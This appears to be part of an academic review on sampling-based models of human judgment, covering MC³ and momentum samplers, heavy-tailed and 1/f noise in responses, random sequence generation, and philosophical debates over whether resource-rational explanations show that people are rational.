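The changes from one answer to the next have heavy tails, meaning that most are small but very large ones are far more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, about one change in 740 is more than three standard deviations below the average. In the tapping data that Sanborn and colleagues analyse, the same share of changes was more than about five standard deviations below the average, which on a bell curve would happen only once in 3.5 million changes.

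The answers also drift slowly, in a pattern called 1/f noise. To measure it, researchers split the series into fast and slow waves and calculate the power of each, roughly how much of the variation it accounts for. Independent answers have equal power at every frequency. In 1/f noise, power is inversely proportional to frequency, so a wave lasting 100 taps has ten times the power of one lasting 10. In a random walk, where each answer adds an independent step to the last, the longer wave has 100 times the power of the shorter one.

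Finally, large changes between answers tend to come close together, as do small ones, even though the direction of the next change is hard to predict. Economists call this volatility clustering and have long observed it in market prices.

| Pattern | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|
| Heavy tails | Estimates of fixed and changing time intervals, price predictions, pauses between animal names |
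| 1/f noise | Estimates of time and length, response times in mental rotation and visual search, switches between two views of an ambiguous cube |
| Volatility clustering | Estimates of fixed and changing time intervals, price predictions |

*Does sample rate introduce an artifact in spectral analysis of continuous processes?* lists word naming and people's ratings of their own self-esteem as further cases where 1/f noise appears, and notes that the origin of this noise is still disputed.

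### Why simple samplers fail

In *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017) asked which sampling algorithms could reproduce heavy tails and 1/f noise. They simulated independent sampling, a simple Metropolis chain, and Metropolis-coupled Markov chain Monte Carlo (MC³), which runs several chains at once.

The test for heavy tails used a landscape with 15 separate peaks of probability and measured the distance between successive samples. If the probability of a jump is proportional to (distance)^−μ, then when μ is 2, a jump twice as long is a quarter as likely. The test for 1/f noise used samples from a bell curve and measured how quickly power fell as frequency rose. The exponent of this decline is 0 for independent samples, 1 for 1/f noise and 2 for a random walk.

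| | People | Independent samples | Simple chain | MC³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump exponent, μ | 1.37 to 1.98 (naming animals) | −0.59 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Frequency exponent | 0.9 to 1.2 (estimating time) | −0.01 | 1.64 | 1.01 |

Independent samples don't depend on earlier ones, so they can't drift. The simple chain takes small steps, so it rarely crosses the gaps between peaks. Adding occasional long steps doesn't help much, because most of them land somewhere improbable and the chain rejects them. MC³ comes closest to human behavior on both measures. Its jump exponent is slightly too low in this simulation, but it came within the human range when the researchers changed the distance between the peaks.

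MC³ works by giving each chain a "temperature", T. A chain at temperature T replaces every probability π with π^(1/T), which makes peaks and valleys more alike. Suppose someone is naming animals and has reached "dog", which has a probability of 0.4. "Lion" has the same probability, but the only way there is through an intermediate idea with a probability of 0.001. At a temperature of 1, a chain that considers this idea accepts it with probability

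0.001 / 0.4 = 0.0025

or once in 400 times. At a temperature of 4, it accepts the idea with probability

0.0025^(1/4) = 0.22

so the hot chain gets across far more easily. The two chains can then swap places. The swap follows a version of the Metropolis rule, and its probability here is

(probability of the hot chain's idea / probability of the cold chain's idea)^(1 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 1

A proposed swap always goes ahead if the hot chain has reached "lion", but only about 1 percent of the time if that chain is still at the intermediate idea. People report only the cold chain's samples, so an observer sees small steps around "dog" and then a sudden jump to "lion".

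The time estimates form a bell curve with a single peak, so people would gain nothing from using MC³ in that task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the brain might use it anyway, because it is hard to know that a distribution has no other peaks. They also accept that other algorithms might match the data.

1/f noise is particularly weak evidence on its own, because the sum of as few as three simple processes with different memory spans can approximate it. *Behavior Stability and Individual Differences in Pavlovian Extended Conditioning* describes a theory of this kind, in which different cognitive systems combine to produce the noise by accident. MC³ has the advantage of also producing heavy tails and, in later simulations, volatility clustering.

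### Animals, intervals and prices

Until recently, researchers had found heavy tails and 1/f noise in different tasks and explained them with different theories. In *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022) looked for both patterns in the same tasks. They found both in time estimation and in tasks such as naming as many animals as possible. When people name animals, they usually produce several in quick succession and occasionally pause for much longer. Treating these pauses as jumps assumes that a longer pause means a greater mental distance between one animal and the next, but people might also pause to check whether they have already named an animal.

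Price prediction provides a test with a known ideal answer. If a price follows a random walk, its next change is unpredictable, so the best forecast is the latest price. The Warwick researchers found that people's forecasts were too volatile and contained too many extreme changes. They simplified the task in stages, removing outside information, interaction between participants and finally any resemblance to a market, until people were only reproducing time intervals. The main statistical features of market prices appeared at every stage, so these features can arise without traders influencing one another.

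Sanborn and colleagues report that MC³ fitted the overwhelming majority of individual forecasters better than models without sampling, including ones based on learning from errors. The fitted models also allowed for response noise, but it contributed little. But when MC³ samples from a bell curve, its jumps, though heavy-tailed, may be less extreme than people's. To match people's jumps, a modeller may have to assume that people's beliefs about the interval are themselves heavy-tailed.

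### What random sequences reveal

In the tasks so far, people report an estimate or a forecast, not the samples used to make it. Asking them for random items may reveal the samples more directly. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked 20 people to say random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. They were supposed to make every height equally likely in one sequence and as common as it really is in the other. The researchers then shuffled each person's sequence 10,000 times to see what the same items would look like in a random order.

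| | People | Same items shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last height | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Moves to an adjacent height | 22% | 7% |
| Changes direction | 47% | 65% |
| Average step | 10 | 18 |

An older explanation, the schema account, is that people apply learned habits such as counting upwards, and switch to another habit when the sequence starts to look predictable. This theory predicts that people will use all the items about equally often. But when asked for realistic heights, most people produced more of a bell curve, as they would if they were sampling from their beliefs.

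People also changed direction in their sequences less often than MC³ predicts. Small steps alone make such changes less frequent, partly because someone who approaches the end of a range slowly has to turn back less often. But in the middle of the range, an ordinary chain should change direction about half the time, and people did so only 41 percent of the time. They seemed to keep going in the direction they had started.

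To explain this, the researchers tried chains with momentum. These algorithms treat a sample like a ball rolling over a probability landscape, using the local slope to determine where it moves next. In the version with "recycled" momentum, the ball keeps some of its previous direction at each step. The researchers compared six chain algorithms with independent sampling and a computer version of the schema account. They also tested about 20 more people in each of two tasks with newly learned syllables, one laid out in a row and the other in a grid. The table shows how many people each kind of model predicted best. It omits the grid task because the schema model can't handle it.

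| Task | Chain algorithms | Schema model | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights, all equally likely | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Heights, realistic | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Syllables in a row | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Across the three tasks combined, the best model ran several chains and recycled its momentum. But this result depends heavily on the task with realistic heights, which the schema model was not designed to produce. Without that task, the combined evidence would favour the schema model over the chains. The schema model's syllable result also rests on a generous assumption, that people could form habits for syllables they had only just learned. Even so, the chains repeated items too often both with syllables and with equally likely heights, and with those heights their steps were also generally too large.

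Trying to be random is a peculiar activity, but it seems to reveal something about ordinary thought. *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* (2026) found that people depart from randomness in much the same way when they report whatever comes to mind. It also fitted sampling models to both kinds of sequence. For many people the same model fitted both best, and their estimated settings correlated strongly between the two. People showed stable differences in how much each item depended on earlier ones.

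The speed of random generation is harder to reconcile with estimates of how many samples people use to judge probabilities. Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues (2024), in *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random*, found that people produce an effectively random item only once every four to five seconds, although individuals vary widely. Sundh and colleagues estimated that a probability judgment uses three to seven independent samples. At the speed of random generation, that would take 12 to 35 seconds. Silent sampling may well be faster than speech, but a theory that uses one algorithm for both tasks needs to explain the difference.

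### One stream of samples for many answers

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) is an attempt to derive different kinds of answer from one algorithm. The model uses MC³ to draw autocorrelated samples, meaning that each resembles the ones before it, and adds rules for turning them into responses.

Suppose a person sees a cloud of dots flash on a screen and has to judge whether there were more than 25. Their samples are 26, 24, 23 and 24. They stop sampling when one answer leads by two, which happens at the fourth sample.

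| Response | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The answer with more samples | 25 or fewer, by 3 to 1 |
| Estimate | The last sample | 24 |
| Confidence | The Bayesian sampler's formula with β at 1 | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Response time | The time taken to draw the samples | Four samples |

If the experimenter asks only for a probability, the model uses the same formula but draws a fixed number of samples, because there is no choice to make.

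The model correctly predicts that people are more confident in quick decisions. Someone whose first two samples agree stops with a confidence of 75 percent, while someone who needs 100 samples to get a lead of two ends with 51 percent. When an experimenter asks for greater accuracy, people become slower but more confident. The model reproduces this by requiring a larger lead. With a lead of four, the quickest decision has a confidence of 83 percent. In the standard ideal model of such choices, confidence depends only on the required strength of evidence, so it can't explain why people given the same instructions are more confident in their quicker decisions.

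The dependence between samples explains why errors are often slow in difficult tasks. Suppose 70 percent of samples favour the right answer in the long run, but the next sample is right 85 percent of the time after a right one and wrong 65 percent of the time after a wrong one. Someone who stops once one answer leads by two samples then takes an average of 2.5 samples when they choose the right answer and 2.7 when they choose the wrong one. With independent samples, both averages would be 3.4.

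In easy tasks done at speed, errors tend to be faster than correct answers. The model explains these errors by assuming that people start with one imaginary sample for whichever answer was right last time. They then need only one real sample for that answer instead of two, so they make quick mistakes when the right answer changes.

The model also predicts that people will be more overconfident when they produce a range than when they judge one. In the model, a person who forms a 60 percent confidence interval from five samples uses the second-lowest and second-highest as its ends. If the samples are independent, this interval contains on average only a third of the person's own distribution, so people should be badly overconfident. But if the experimenter supplies a range and asks for the chance that the answer is inside it, people can use the proportion of their samples that fall there,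 which is right on average. Experiments have found severe overconfidence when people produce ranges and little when they judge them.

The wording of a question can affect estimates for a related reason. Someone asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week considers two possibilities, while someone asking which day will be hottest considers seven. The model adds one imaginary sample for each possibility. With five real samples and an underlying belief of one in seven, its average estimate for Sunday is 24 percent under the first wording and 14 percent under the second. People also give higher estimates under the first wording.

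Removing parts of the model shows what each part explains. If the samples are independent, the model no longer produces anchoring or slow errors. If the number of samples is fixed, it no longer produces slow errors or the repulsion of estimates from nearby comparison values. Without the head start from the previous trial, it no longer produces fast errors.

### Where the model falls short

Most of these successes are qualitative. With one consistent set of parameters, the simulations predict the direction of the effects but not the exact answers people gave. Many of the effects would also appear with any chain whose samples resemble one another. The range of effects the model reproduces is therefore good evidence that people draw dependent samples, but weaker evidence that they use MC³.

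Some of the model's predictions look doubtful. A person who draws more samples before a decision should show less anchoring in the estimate that follows, so time pressure should increase anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in four studies. The model also links confidence to the number of samples, so people should tend to be more confident in their errors when errors are faster than correct answers. Experimenters could test this directly.

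Sanborn and colleagues also note that researchers have not yet applied it to the tasks that provided the best evidence for computational noise, and that it needs to be extended to choices based on preference. It is also not obvious why drawing samples of hypotheses would make people's errors grow with the size of what they are judging, a familiar pattern that sensory noise explains well.

The sampling model's main rivals are drift-diffusion models, in which a running total of noisy evidence moves towards one of two thresholds. The threshold it reaches first determines the choice, and the time it takes determines the response time. Modellers can reproduce slow errors by letting the strength of the evidence vary between trials, and fast errors by letting the starting point vary. A drift-diffusion model stores only the total, so in its usual form it can't supply an estimate of the number of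 dots or a range. But researchers can fit it to individual data in detail and interpret the parameters they recover. They can't yet do this with the sampling model, because it has no formula for the probability of a given set of responses, and nobody has established that all its parameters can be recovered.

In the usual drift-diffusion account, extra time helps because people gather more evidence, while in the sampling account it helps because they think further about the evidence they have. Both could be true, since people might first gather evidence and then sample from the resulting beliefs.

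### Making a fair comparison

When a model has no usable formula, researchers can simulate it many times and see which settings produce data like a person's. Castillo and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences from each of their eight models and compared them with people's sequences on measures such as repetitions and step sizes. The conclusions depend on which measures are used. For example, they would have had much less reason to include momentum if they had ignored changes of direction.

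Before trusting such a method, researchers should test whether it can identify the model that produced simulated data. For heights that were all equally likely, the method identified 99 percent of the independent sequences, 95 percent of the schema sequences and 86 percent of those from chains. But it attributed 27 percent of the sequences from the model that eventually won to the same model without recycled momentum. For syllables in a row, it misidentified 64 percent of the independent sequences and 82 percent of those from chains, so that task reveals little about which chain people use.

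Fitting the models to individuals matters because an average can resemble a process that nobody uses. For example, pigeons that each learned abruptly had a smooth average learning curve. A model that fits a person well should also reproduce that person's behaviour. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (2025), which develops a rival model of random sequences, simulated 20 virtual participants from each real person's settings and compared their sequences with the person's own and with shuffled versions.

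The choice of models can also bias a comparison. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) points out that many studies compare a perfect Bayesian model with imperfect heuristic models. If the Bayesian model fits better, researchers may conclude that people are optimal without having tested an imprecise Bayesian model. The paper recommends testing each strategy both with and without computational errors. The same applies to sampling models, since a person might carry out a simple sampling algorithm unreliably or a sophisticated one well.

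The Warwick group has done much of this work, but other researchers can now run these tests with samplr, a free R package maintained by Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026). It simulates the main sampling algorithms, and a companion package, samplrData, contains data from the experiments.

### The search for one algorithm by 2026

Independent sampling is now hard to defend as a general account of what comes to mind, because people's repeated estimates, forecasts and random sequences all depend on their earlier answers. Simple chains also fail on several of these tasks. Researchers agree less on what should replace these algorithms. MC³ does well with time intervals and prices, but chains with momentum describe random sequences better, and the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler still uses MC³. The random-sequence comparison left out particle filters, which suit learning from observations that arrive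 one at a time. People may use one algorithm to search their existing beliefs and another to revise them.

The stable settings in the 2026 study are encouraging, but both of its tasks involved producing a sequence. Sanborn and colleagues hope eventually to use how a person samples in one task to predict their behaviour in a very different one. For example, someone whose random numbers change slowly should also give estimates closer to an anchor.

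## Judging whether the explanation makes people rational

Suppose researchers have traced a bias to a particular sampling algorithm. It is tempting to go a step further and say that people who show the bias are reasoning as well as anyone could expect. The full argument has five steps:

1. A mind with limited time and memory can't carry out exact Bayesian inference.
2. The most anyone can ask of such a mind is a good approximation.
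3. People use a good approximation.
4. The bias follows from that approximation.
5. So the bias is no sign of irrationality.

Much of the disagreement is over what makes an algorithm "good". It might be good because it would reach the ideal answer given unlimited time, because it does well in the time people have, or because nothing else they could do in that time would work better. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish either of the others.

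### Perfect in the limit, poor in practice

The person at the window recalls past summer days and weights each by how well it explains the grey clouds. After recalling enough days, this person will reach the ideal answer. Suppose they only have to say whether it will rain, and they say yes if rainy days carry more than half of the weight. On grey days, exact inference always gives the answer yes.

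| Method | Right on grey days |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% |
| Recall 1 day | 42% |
| Recall 5 days | 54% |
| Recall 20 days | 56% |
| Recall 100 days | 62% |
| Always take grey clouds to mean rain | 63% |
| Exact inference | 63% |

An algorithm that would be perfect if it could recall unlimited days does worse than a coin flip when it recalls only one. Predicting rain whenever the clouds are grey works as well as exact inference and requires no recall, although this rule can't produce a probability and wouldn't improve with more time.

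In a drier place the order reverses. If only 5 summer days in 100 are rainy, 94 are sunny and 1 has a fire, grey clouds mean rain just 28 percent of the time, so the rule is right only that often. Someone who recalls a single day is right on 70 percent of grey days, close to the 72 percent that exact inference achieves. How well an algorithm performs therefore depends on the environment, and is hard to predict from its behaviour with unlimited samples.

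Sanborn and colleagues presented the particle filter for learning categories as a more rational approximation than Anderson's shortcut because it converges on the ideal. Icard objects that convergence doesn't explain why a learner who uses the filter would be well adapted to the world. He has a similar objection to Vul and colleagues' argument that one sample is often best, because they compared one sample with other numbers of samples but not with methods that don't sample.

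### The best use of limited resources

The claim that nothing else would work better has a precise form. Computer scientists call a program bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. They define the resource-rational mind as the one that, of all the minds a human brain could support, has the highest expected utility over a lifetime. To make the problem manageable, they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic for each. It is the one that maximizes

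expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

over all the heuristics the brain can run. The cost is an opportunity cost, because attention spent on one decision isn't available for the next. People also know their environment only from limited experience, so a final version of the formula averages this quantity over every environment consistent with what experience and evolution have taught them.

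The brain can always meet this standard in principle, because the standard compares only things the brain can do. How well an algorithm rates depends on the quality of its results and the resources it uses, not on whether it resembles Bayesian inference.

Icard's own measure subtracts expected costs from expected payoffs. In his simulations of category learning, a simple learner that relied on past frequencies did nearly as well after 30 objects as the best of the more elaborate learners. It would come first if each stored grouping subtracted more than 0.002 points and its own tally subtracted nothing. Icard doubts that people usually see 30 objects before they have to guess, but the example still supports his general point that, once costs are included, the best algorithm may look nothing like the ideal model.

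### Heuristics that need no Bayesian ideal

This is a problem for the argument that, because exact inference is impossible, a good approximation is the most anyone can ask. Perhaps nobody should ask for an approximation at all. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the mind's limits, and that it may be rational to take the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles might take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the rest. Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed Simon's ideas into the theory of ecological rationality. It holds that people use simple heuristics that exploit the structure of natural environments, and that a heuristic should be judged by how well it works there, no matter how little it resembles Bayes' rule.

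Lieder and Griffiths accept most of this, and describe resource rationality as a non-standard version of ecological rationality. They point out that the two approaches can reach the same heuristic. Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that choosing the first option that meets an adaptive threshold is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. The Bayesian ideal also remains useful for measurement. In the dry region, researchers can use it to show that a person who is right 70 percent of the time has almost nothing left to gain. But used this way, it is the researcher's standard, and people can do well by it without approximating Bayesian inference in their heads.

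Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, adds that modellers usually decide how people represent a problem before looking for the best algorithm, and so solve only half the problem. One of his examples is predicting where a shopper in a mall will walk next. A Bayesian model infers the shopper's goal from the steps so far and then works out the likely route. Someone could instead expect shoppers to keep going in the same direction, without considering their goals. An analysis that starts from the goal-based model can find the best way to approximate it, but can't show that a cruder representation would have worked better.

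### Approximation can be as hard as the exact answer

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij raise a different objection to the argument in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Computer scientists have proved that approximating Bayesian inference is, in general, as intractable as doing it exactly. This challenges Bayesian modellers, who often say that people only approximate the computations that would take impossibly long.

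A puzzle shows why. A box has 30 switches and a light. Someone tosses a coin and sets the switches at random. If the coin lands heads, the light comes on only if the switches satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". If it lands tails, the light comes on only if every switch is off. If the light comes on, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

If k settings of the switches satisfy the conditions, the answer is k/(k + 1), because the light can come on in k ways with heads and in one way with tails. The answer is zero if no setting satisfies the conditions and at least 50 percent if any does. An estimate guaranteed to be within 20 percentage points would therefore be enough to tell whether the conditions can be satisfied, and nobody knows a method that can tell this quickly for every list of conditions as the number of switches grows.

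Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty. If exactly one setting works, someone who imagines random tosses and settings will picture the lamp coming on about once in a billion attempts. A Markov chain that changes one switch at a time will rarely move away from a setting that lights the lamp, because nearly every neighbouring setting leaves the lamp off.

Kwisthout and colleagues argue that the sampling proposal doesn't by itself resolve the objection that inference is intractable, though they don't conclude that brains can't sample. Their argument also undermines the calculation in favour of taking one sample, which assumed that people could draw exact samples from the posterior, each in a modest, fixed amount of time.

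The natural reply is that everyday problems are not designed to be hard. Computer scientists know that exact inference becomes manageable roughly when each variable has few possible values and the diagram of which variables affect which is close to a tree. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, observes that they know less about when approximate inference becomes manageable, and looks for such conditions.

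However, if everyday problems are simple enough for a few samples to work well, exact inference may be feasible too, and the argument can no longer start from the claim that it isn't. Isaac Davis notes that approximation is sometimes less efficient than exact computation. A defender of human rationality therefore has to show that people's problems are too complex for exact inference but simple enough for a few samples to work well.

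### Fitting the costs to the behaviour

To show that people use a good approximation, researchers have to know how much time and effort thinking takes. Usually they don't, so they estimate this from the behaviour they want to explain, which can prove little. In the earlier analysis of quick choices, when errors lose as much as correct choices gain, any odd number of samples is optimal for some ratio of action time to sample time. A researcher who infers the ratio from the number of samples will therefore always find that people are rational.

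Critics had made the same complaint about Bayesian models that left out the demands of computation. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that rational models need firmer constraints from psychological mechanisms. Bowers and Davis object in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the models become unfalsifiable. Modellers have even more freedom when they can also adjust the algorithm and the penalties for computation.

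Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs*, replied that these critics had misdescribed what Bayesian models are for and had not compared those models with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis maintained that in practice these researchers do claim optimality.

A similar exchange followed the 2020 article on resource rationality, which the journal published with 25 commentaries and a response. In his commentary, Dobromir Rahnev argued that resource rationality, which the article presented as a method for finding models, can't support the article's claim that people's ways of deciding "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational". For example, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. One modeller can describe this as the best decision for someone who misperceives the probabilities, and another as a poor decision by someone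 who perceives them more accurately. To test rationality, Rahnev wants researchers to measure each person's misperceptions beforehand and use models with no free parameters.

In their response, Lieder and Griffiths agree that their method can't prove that people are resource-rational, and say its successes prove only that the assumption is useful. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means a successful model doesn't establish that people's approximation is a good one, which the argument for rationality requires.

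Their remedy is to measure the limits independently. A heuristic has to be optimal for the limits people actually have, and a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. In another commentary, Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed a tighter rule, that modellers express every limit as a capacity to transmit information, so that they can't invent a new kind of limit for each task. Lieder and Griffiths replied that lack of time and lack of memory are different limits, and that their approach already requires evidence for any limit a modeller assumes.

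Studying children is one way to get such evidence, because researchers can estimate how children's resources grow. Several studies had found that children younger than about 8 to 12 don't combine different sources of information ideally. Bejjanki and Aslin report that when they simplified a task, six- and seven-year-olds combined what they had learned with what they saw as well as adults did. The children apparently had the right method but lacked the resources to use it on harder problems. This supports a limit on resources without inferring it from the errors alone, though it doesn't show that the children made the best use of their resources.

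Choosing which studies to report can also make people look rational. Marcus and Davis argued that researchers choose tasks and models selectively, which undermines claims of optimality based on Bayesian models. In their 2020 response, Lieder and Griffiths say they have seen no evidence of this in resource-rational research, but they accept that researchers might leave failed analyses unpublished or avoid studying behaviour that seems hopelessly irrational.

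Even a well-measured limit may not reveal which algorithm the mind uses. In their commentary, Sanborn and colleagues list three accounts of biased probability judgments, all arguably making good use of resources. Averaging the probabilities of an event's parts can be more accurate than the correct rule when the inputs are noisy, quantum models reduce what the mind has to represent, and sampling saves time. Resource rationality doesn't determine which account is right, because the three assume different limits. Sanborn and colleagues favour sampling because the time it takes is the best-established demand on resources, but agree that only experiments can settle the matter. Until then, a defender may know that some efficient algorithm could produce a bias without knowing that one does.

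### Deciding how long to think

To draw the best number of samples, a person has to work out what that number is, which takes thought. Deciding how much thought to give that question takes more thought, and so on without end. If rationality required the best choice at every level, nobody could ever start sampling.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to solve the formula themselves, because they use heuristics they get from evolution, learning and other people. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 account of shopping, by contrast, shoppers themselves weigh the value of visiting another store against the trouble of going there. Weighing effort against accuracy perfectly on every occasion would be harder than making the decisions, so resource rationality can't require it. Even a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse or think for too long.

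Some reflection on how long to think may still be worthwhile. In Icard's simulation of varied decisions, the flexible learner did better than one that always drew the best fixed number of samples, even after a deduction for deciding how many to draw. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, analyses such reflection in terms of the value of information, treating further thought much like gathering information from the world. It is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and effort required. People can follow a habit that satisfies this condition without checking it each time, so the regress can stop after one level.

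This answer relies on evolution and learning, which have limits too. Ma and Woodford point out that nobody can know an environment's statistics for certain from finite experience, which limits how efficient learned habits can become. The philosopher Armin Schulz asks why humans didn't simply evolve to settle for what is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths concede that if many mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not find the best one.

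The quick choices described earlier are such a case. With a one-point penalty for errors, taking one sample per choice earned less than 2 percent more than taking three, a difference small enough to be hard to learn from. If people do draw only one sample, they may do so for a reason unrelated to this gain.

### Costly mistakes

If people think as much as a decision deserves, they should make few careless errors when their lives are at stake. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticized Bayesian models of cognition, object in their commentary that people drive drunk, die while taking selfies and have forgotten to open their parachutes. They add that ordinary memory can't be at the brain's limit, because people remember far more after learning simple techniques, such as imagining each item at a place along a familiar route.

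Lieder and Griffiths reply that a mechanism can be the best on average across the situations a person meets and still fail badly in some of them. They suggest that human memory is better suited to the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to memorizing ten-digit numbers.

Defenders of the explanation are right that single disasters can't refute a claim about averages. But the claim is very hard to test unless they say in advance which situations count, and our ancestors' problems are even harder to measure than our own. Experiments that vary the stakes are better evidence than anecdotes. Payment has had little effect on base-rate neglect, and in the anchoring experiments it helped only under some conditions. A defender can say that people had no more capacity to devote to those problems, or that further steps would have achieved nothing.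 The bias would then come from a fixed limit instead of a sensible saving of effort, and the defender would still have to show that people use their fixed capacity well.

People also err by taking too much care. In a 2014 study that Lieder and Griffiths review, Holmes and Cohen found that people making rapid perceptual judgments would have earned more reward if they had gathered less evidence before answering. This counts against the idea that people always make the best use of their time, but it also shows that researchers can test whether people are resource-rational and find that they aren't.

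### Mistakes in the wrong direction

Mandelbaum and colleagues raise a different objection, that limited computation can explain why people move too little towards the right answer but not why they sometimes move away from it. In a 1975 experiment by Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the son of God read a made-up news report that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to a fraud. Those who rejected the report did not change their beliefs, while those who accepted it came to believe more strongly that Jesus was divine.

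In their other example, one box weighs 250 grams and two others of the same size weigh 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone, and then all three together, say that the heavy box felt heavier alone, which is impossible if they are comparing weights correctly.

Lieder and Griffiths' Bayesian model of the boxes assumes that people estimate volume and density separately, pull both estimates towards typical values, and multiply them. Suppose the typical values are halfway between the two cases, at 2 boxes' volume and 177 grams per box. If people give their evidence a weight of 0.2 for volume and 0.5 for density, they will judge the single box to weigh 1.8 × 213 = 384 grams and the stack to weigh 2.2 × 140 = 308 grams. A Bayesian can therefore experience the illusion. But with these typical values, the single box seems heavier only if people trust their evidence about density more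 than their evidence about volume, which is odd when they can see the boxes.

Lieder and Griffiths cite earlier Bayesian models to explain beliefs that harden against the evidence. Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that one such model explains the hardening by people's distrust of the source of a report, whereas the believers who hardened were those who accepted the report. Lieder and Griffiths do not answer that objection in their response.

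Moving the wrong way doesn't by itself rule out sampling, because a Markov chain that starts in a bad place can do the same, as in the example of the grandmother's stomach cancer. But that chain would correct itself with more time. Nothing suggests that Batson's believers would have corrected their beliefs if they had thought for longer, and a wish to protect a cherished belief explains the result more simply.

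### Excusing a process and justifying a belief

If a bias comes from the best algorithm a person could have used, it would be unfair to blame the person, but the belief may still be unsupported. In the frozen-lake example, the walker who imagined falling through the ice half the time usually made the right choice with five samples, but overestimated the danger. The fact that the method keeps people alive doesn't support the inflated estimate.

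Philosophers distinguish practical rationality, which concerns how well a person pursues their goals, from epistemic rationality, which concerns whether their beliefs fit the evidence. In *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, Arnon Levy (2023) considers two defences of the view that Bayesian models show people to be epistemically rational. He rejects the first, that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, because he thinks it stretches the word "approximation" too far. He is more sympathetic to the second, that the mind is rational given its limited resources, but mainly as a guide to research.

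Matteo Colombo, another philosopher, asks why anyone ought to be resource-rational. Philosophers defend the ordinary rules of probability by pointing to the sure losses and needless inaccuracy that come with incoherent beliefs. He doubts that such arguments carry over to resource rationality. They even seem to count against a person who saves effort by holding incoherent beliefs. Lieder and Griffiths reply that expected utility theory justifies their standard, because a resource-rational mind gets the most utility that its limits allow. This defence is practical and doesn't make such a person's beliefs any more coherent.

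The practical standard also has strange consequences for belief. Christopher Kalbach notes that a character in *The Lion King* thinks the stars are fireflies stuck in the sky. The belief takes little effort and does no harm, so it seems resource-rational, while Galileo's years of labour do not. Lieder and Griffiths answer that it depends on what a person values, and that someone who cares above all about knowledge can rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics. But then two people with the same evidence could share the same false belief, and one would be rational only because they cared less about the truth. That is acceptable as a judgment of how they spend their time, but hard to accept as a judgment of the belief itself.

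Icard defends the practical standard for inference in general. He borrows an example from the logician Johan van Benthem, in which a waiter brings three dishes to a table. After learning who ordered two of them, the waiter concludes that the remaining person gets the third. Logic can't explain why the waiter draws this conclusion, since countless others follow from the same information, but only this one helps the waiter deliver the food. Icard therefore treats inference as a means to an end and judges a mental process by how much it contributes to that end. His argument is persuasive about which questions people should think about and for how long. But the waiter's conclusion is also true and follows from the evidence, which often can't be said of the biased estimates that rational process models explain.

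Icard also suggests that the underlying beliefs, or subjective probabilities, are tendencies to produce samples. Someone whose mind would come up with "rain" 63 percent of the time believes in rain to degree 0.63, even if they have never represented that number. His proposal is a response to critics who doubt that people have probabilities in their heads at all, because probabilities seem too complex to store and too precise, and because people's judgments are incoherent. On Icard's view, a person can have coherent beliefs and still report incoherent probabilities, because each report depends on only a few samples. The belief behind a mistaken report could therefore be reasonable.

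This works best when samples are independent, because the person then has one stable tendency. If people sample with a Markov chain and stop early, their tendency depends on where the chain started. In the example about African countries, people with the same stored knowledge gave very different answers after five steps because they started from different anchors. A defender could identify the belief with the tendency the chain would reach in the long run, but people rarely think for that long, and their decisions depend on the samples they draw. If their beliefs are instead the tendencies they have when they decide, the anchor has biased the beliefs themselves.
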